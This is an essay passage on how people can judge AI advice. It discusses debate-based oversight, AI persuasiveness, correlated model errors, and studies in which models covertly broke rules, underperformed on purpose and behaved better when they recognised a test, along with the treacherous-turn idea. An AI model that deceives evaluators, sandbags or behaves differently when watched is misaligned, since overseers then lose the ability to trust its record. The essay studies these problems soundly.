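Most useful advice has no formal proof, but an AI system can still give arguments for it. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge and rewarding the winner. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one.

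For example, suppose the mill's ledgers hold 1,024 entries, and the granddaughter has time to look up only one. The first system claims that the entries add up to a profit of 400 coins, and the second says that this is false. The second asks the first for the totals of the two halves of the ledgers, and the granddaughter checks that these add up to 400. If 400 is wrong, at least one of the half-totals must be wrong too. The second system picks a wrong half and asks for the totals of its halves, and so on. After ten rounds they disagree about a single entry, which she looks up. As long as the second system can add, the first can't successfully defend a false total, however clever it is.

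Irving and his colleagues showed that, under ideal conditions, debate lets a judge with little time settle the same very wide class of problems as Shamir's interactive proofs. In their small experiment with handwritten digits, a simple program identified a digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. When two competing systems chose the pixels, one of them arguing for the true digit, the program was right 88.9% of the time.

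Arguments about treaties are harder to divide into parts than ledgers are. A dishonest system can give a long argument containing a mistake that its honest opponent can't locate and so can't show the judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a version of debate in which one system breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how probable each part is. They proved that an honest system can win, but only if the argument doesn't depend on tiny differences in those probabilities. It is unclear how many arguments about politics or ethics meet this condition.

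Experiments on weaker judges have given mixed results. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people, some of them initially sceptical of the mainstream view, to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides judged about 10% more accurately than those who heard a single adviser. Levy expected a well-prepared debater to beat a genuine expert on climate change, but the expert in his example was the poorer speaker. The truthful side seems to have an advantage when both sides argue equally well.

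In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system grows. They measured the gap on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a player with a 400-point lead scores about ten times as many points as the opponent. They estimated that an overseer 400 points weaker than the system would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 9% to 14% of the time in three other games, including one about hidden flaws in computer code. These games were simplified, and the success rates may not carry over to real oversight, but they suggest that debate is one of the better cases.

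### Persuasion without an opponent

The granddaughter usually hears only one system. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An earlier study of about 77,000 people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), found that the training and prompting methods that made systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

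So being convinced by such a system may be very weak evidence. If it could convince her of a true claim 90% of the time and of a false one 80% of the time, her conviction would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.125. She can get some idea of the ratio by asking one copy of the system for the best case for selling the mill and another copy for the best case against. If each case convinces her while she is reading it, reading only one would have given her little evidence about whether to sell. She couldn't easily have done this with the stranger, who would have remembered what he said the first time.

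Many systems also display step-by-step reasoning before they answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this text makes a system look like a careful thinker, and therefore worth deferring to. They cite studies in which the displayed steps didn't match how the model had reached its answer, and research in which an explanation increased people's trust even though its content was random. They would discourage people from asking systems for reasons at all.

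That claim is too strong when someone can check the reasons. If the system cites the mill's past losses, the granddaughter can check them in the ledgers, however the system came up with the point. Lack and colleagues' claim is more plausible when the reasons are as esoteric as the answer, because the added text can impress her without giving her anything more she can check.

### Systems that recognise a test

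The miller could learn about the stranger's honesty by watching him for a year. Researchers can test an AI system's honesty in thousands of situations in a day, but the results are weaker evidence if the system can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, studied whether training could reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against such conduct before acting. They then tested the models in 26 evaluations that differed from the training and covered more than 180 settings. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

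In a human, a change like this would look like a large improvement in character. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered this part of the reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it expressed awareness of a test and more common if it didn't. So the researchers couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising tests rather than from better behaviour in general.

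Passing tests is weaker evidence that a system is trustworthy if the system can recognise them. How much weaker depends on whether it recognises each test separately or all of them by a shared feature. Suppose a deceptive system misbehaves whenever it doesn't recognise a test, and independently fails to recognise one test in twenty. Its chance of passing a hundred tests is only 0.6% (0.95^100), so a clean record would be excellent evidence against this kind of deception. But if all hundred tests share a feature that gives them away, such as invented company names, a system that has learned this feature will pass every one, and the last ninety-nine tests add no evidence to the first.

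Bostrom described an extreme case he called the *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher compares this idea to sceptical theism. Sceptical theists say that when people see no good reason for some suffering, they can't infer that God has none, because his reasons may be beyond their understanding. Danaher thinks both ideas severely limit what their holders can claim to know. If a treacherous system would behave exactly like a benign one in every test, then good behaviour always has a likelihood ratio of 1, and nobody could ever use behaviour as evidence that any powerful system was safe.

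The models in the 2025 study fell far short of such perfect pretence. They sometimes misbehaved in tests, and their suspicions appeared in written reasoning that researchers could read. The researchers warned that they may not always be able to read a model's reasoning, since they can do so only while it stays close to ordinary English.

### From mathematics to strategy and ethics

An AI system that has proved hundreds of theorems has a longer checkable record than any sage. But as with the stranger's ten correct answers, how much this record supports trusting the system's judgement about a treaty depends on how often skill at checkable questions carries over to questions people can't check.

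We have reason to expect ability in one field to carry over to others less in AI systems than in people. A comment on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* points out that current systems learn much less from each example than humans do, and make up for it by training on far more. They can therefore become superhuman at games, mathematics and coding, where data and feedback are plentiful, while lagging in philosophy and long-term strategy. Great mathematical ability in a person is at least some evidence of general intelligence, but Lack and colleagues warn against inferring general intelligence from a machine's success at a narrow task.

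In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system can learn to do better than a teacher who makes mistakes. They used a small model in place of the human teacher, trained a much larger model on its partly wrong answers, and compared the result with the same large model trained on correct answers. They then measured how much of the gap between the teacher's performance and that of the correctly trained model was closed. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the large model is right 90% of the time when trained on correct answers but 84% when trained on the teacher's, it has recovered 24 of the 30 points, or 80%.

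On a set of language tasks, Burns and colleagues' best method recovered nearly 80% of the gap between a model of about GPT-2's ability and GPT-4. But it recovered only 10% to 20% in predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to giving advice. They also point out that a large model may be more likely to repeat human mistakes than a small model's, because it learned from human writing and may have learned to imitate the mistakes in it.

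*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) describes a method that uses no teacher. It searches for a logically consistent set of answers that the model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On tests of mathematics and of common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on correct answers, which is a better result than the earlier discussion of coherence might suggest. It probably works because models have already learned a lot about these subjects, so the true answers form the most prominent pattern. The method can't find an idea that isn't already prominent in the model. On questions about how to live, the most prominent pattern might be wisdom built up over centuries or whatever people most often write, and coherence wouldn't distinguish them.

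Joe Carlsmith discusses a practical case of the problem in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers would like AI systems to do much of it, but somebody would then have to evaluate the work. Carlsmith distinguishes research that aims to improve a score, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual work, such as arguments about how future systems might behave. Evaluators can check a score quickly and can repeat an experiment, but conceptual work is much harder to evaluate, and human experts still disagree about a lot of it.

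He thinks people can judge an AI researcher by its output or by the process that produced it, for example by how developers trained it and how well its good conduct carries over from work they can check to work they can't. He also suggests that experimental research could come first and improve the tools for evaluating conceptual research. This order is sensible, but the tools have to be ready before people start relying on the conceptual work, and competing companies may not wait. A system trying to mislead its evaluators would also have its best opportunity in the conceptual work.

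### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand witnesses

The granddaughter can ask a thousand copies of the same system her question. Suppose that on nine questions in ten, each copy has an 80% chance of answering correctly, and that on the tenth, each has an 80% chance of giving the same wrong answer. One copy is right 74% of the time. The majority of a thousand copies is right about 90% of the time, because the random errors cancel out, and a million copies would do no better. If the copies' errors were independent, the majority would almost never be wrong.

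Asking several companies' systems the same question helps less than one would hope. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time, and less often with more options. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. These models learned from much the same text, so they are not fully independent sources.

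This also affects the use of AI systems to judge one another. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. People who choose advisers by agreement have the same weakness, but there are many people, and they make different mistakes. If a few similar AI systems do most of the judging, they may all miss a mistake they share.

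Disagreement between systems is more informative than agreement. If two similar systems contradict each other about the treaty, at least one of them is wrong, so the granddaughter knows not to rely on either alone. A system from a different developer, with different training data, is also a better second opinion than another thousand copies of the first.

### Examining a machine

Still, copies make some tests possible that could not be given to a human adviser. The granddaughter can ask two copies the same question, but tell one that she longs to sell the mill and the other that she dreads selling it. If the first advises her to sell and the second to keep it, she has found that the system's advice changes to match her wishes. She can also reword the question, leave out her age, or reverse the order of the options, and no copy will have seen the other versions. Passing these tests shows only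 that such changes don't affect the system's advice, which may still be consistently wrong about the mill.

Researchers with access to the system can also look inside it. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model misbehaved somewhat more often when internal patterns connected with recognising tests were suppressed. Augustine thought that wisdom was visible only to the mind that had it. Nobody has found wisdom inside an AI system, but this experiment is a step towards examining a system's thoughts from outside. So far, researchers can interpret only part of what they find there.

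In other ways a machine is harder to examine than a person. Its training data may include the questions people use to test it, and then a perfect score may show only that it had already seen the answers. First Proof, a set of ten research problems in mathematics, avoided this by using problems whose solutions its contributors hadn't published. A machine's track record also goes out of date quickly. A person's judgement usually changes little in a year, but a company can replace its system overnight, and the new one may have different faults under the same name.

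The miller could also watch the stranger deal with his landlady, who had no reason to arrange what the miller saw. But most of what the granddaughter can learn about the system's conduct comes from the company that sells it, or from outsiders the company let in. She can run the flattery test herself before her offer expires, but she has to take somebody's word for what the researchers saw inside the system.
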